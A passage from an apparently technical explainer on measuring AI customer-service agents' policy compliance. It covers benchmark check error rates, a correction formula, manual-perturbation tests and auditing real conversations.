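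Because of these errors, about a fifth of the failed attempts by the agent with 80% compliance are false alarms, as are more than half of those by the agent with 95% compliance. As agents improve, a larger share of the failures that developers study will come from faults in the benchmark.

If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

`c = (score − m) / (1 − f − m)`

For a score of 78.2%, this gives (0.782 − 0.15) / 0.79, or 80%. But the rates are estimates. If 30 of 200 seeded violations pass, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 10% and 20%. Seeded violations may also be easier or harder to detect than the ones agents commit.

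The correction also assumes that the same error rates apply to every agent, which may be wrong for MANTRA. If some checks require unnecessary lookups, an efficient agent that skips them will trigger more false alarms than one that looks up everything. Suppose two agents both comply 90% of the time and the checks have a 15% miss rate for both, but the false-alarm rate is 2% for one and 10% for the other. They would score 89.7% and 82.5%, a difference due entirely to the checks. Developers should therefore estimate error rates separately for agents with different habits.

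Suppose the developers raise the threshold for the delivery rules from $2,000 to $2,500 in a copy of the operations manual, then generate new checks for Nand's $2,150 laptop. A trace in which the agent assigns a picker but sets no delivery options should fail under the original manual and pass under the changed one. If it still fails, the new checks don't follow the changed manual.

The same change can test whether an agent follows the manual. If it does, it should stop applying the delivery rules to this laptop, while an agent that relies on habit may continue. This test would be especially useful for the tau2-bench domains, because their policies are public and models may have seen them in training. The developers should also reword a rule without changing its meaning, which ought to leave every verdict the same.

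*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares changes in coding agents' benchmark scores with changes in users' ratings across several types of task. The correlation was 0.66 when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but −0.11 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. In the second comparison, larger gains on benchmarks did not go with larger gains in ratings.

User ratings are a poor measure of compliance, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. To see whether the agent with the higher benchmark score breaks fewer rules, a company would need experts to audit a random sample of each agent's real conversations. This takes a lot of work when breaches are rare. If one agent breaks a rule in 2% of conversations and another in 4%, the company would have to audit more than 1,000 conversations per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.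 It could audit fewer by sampling only requests that involve the rules in the benchmark, such as purchase orders and refunds, where breaches should be more common.
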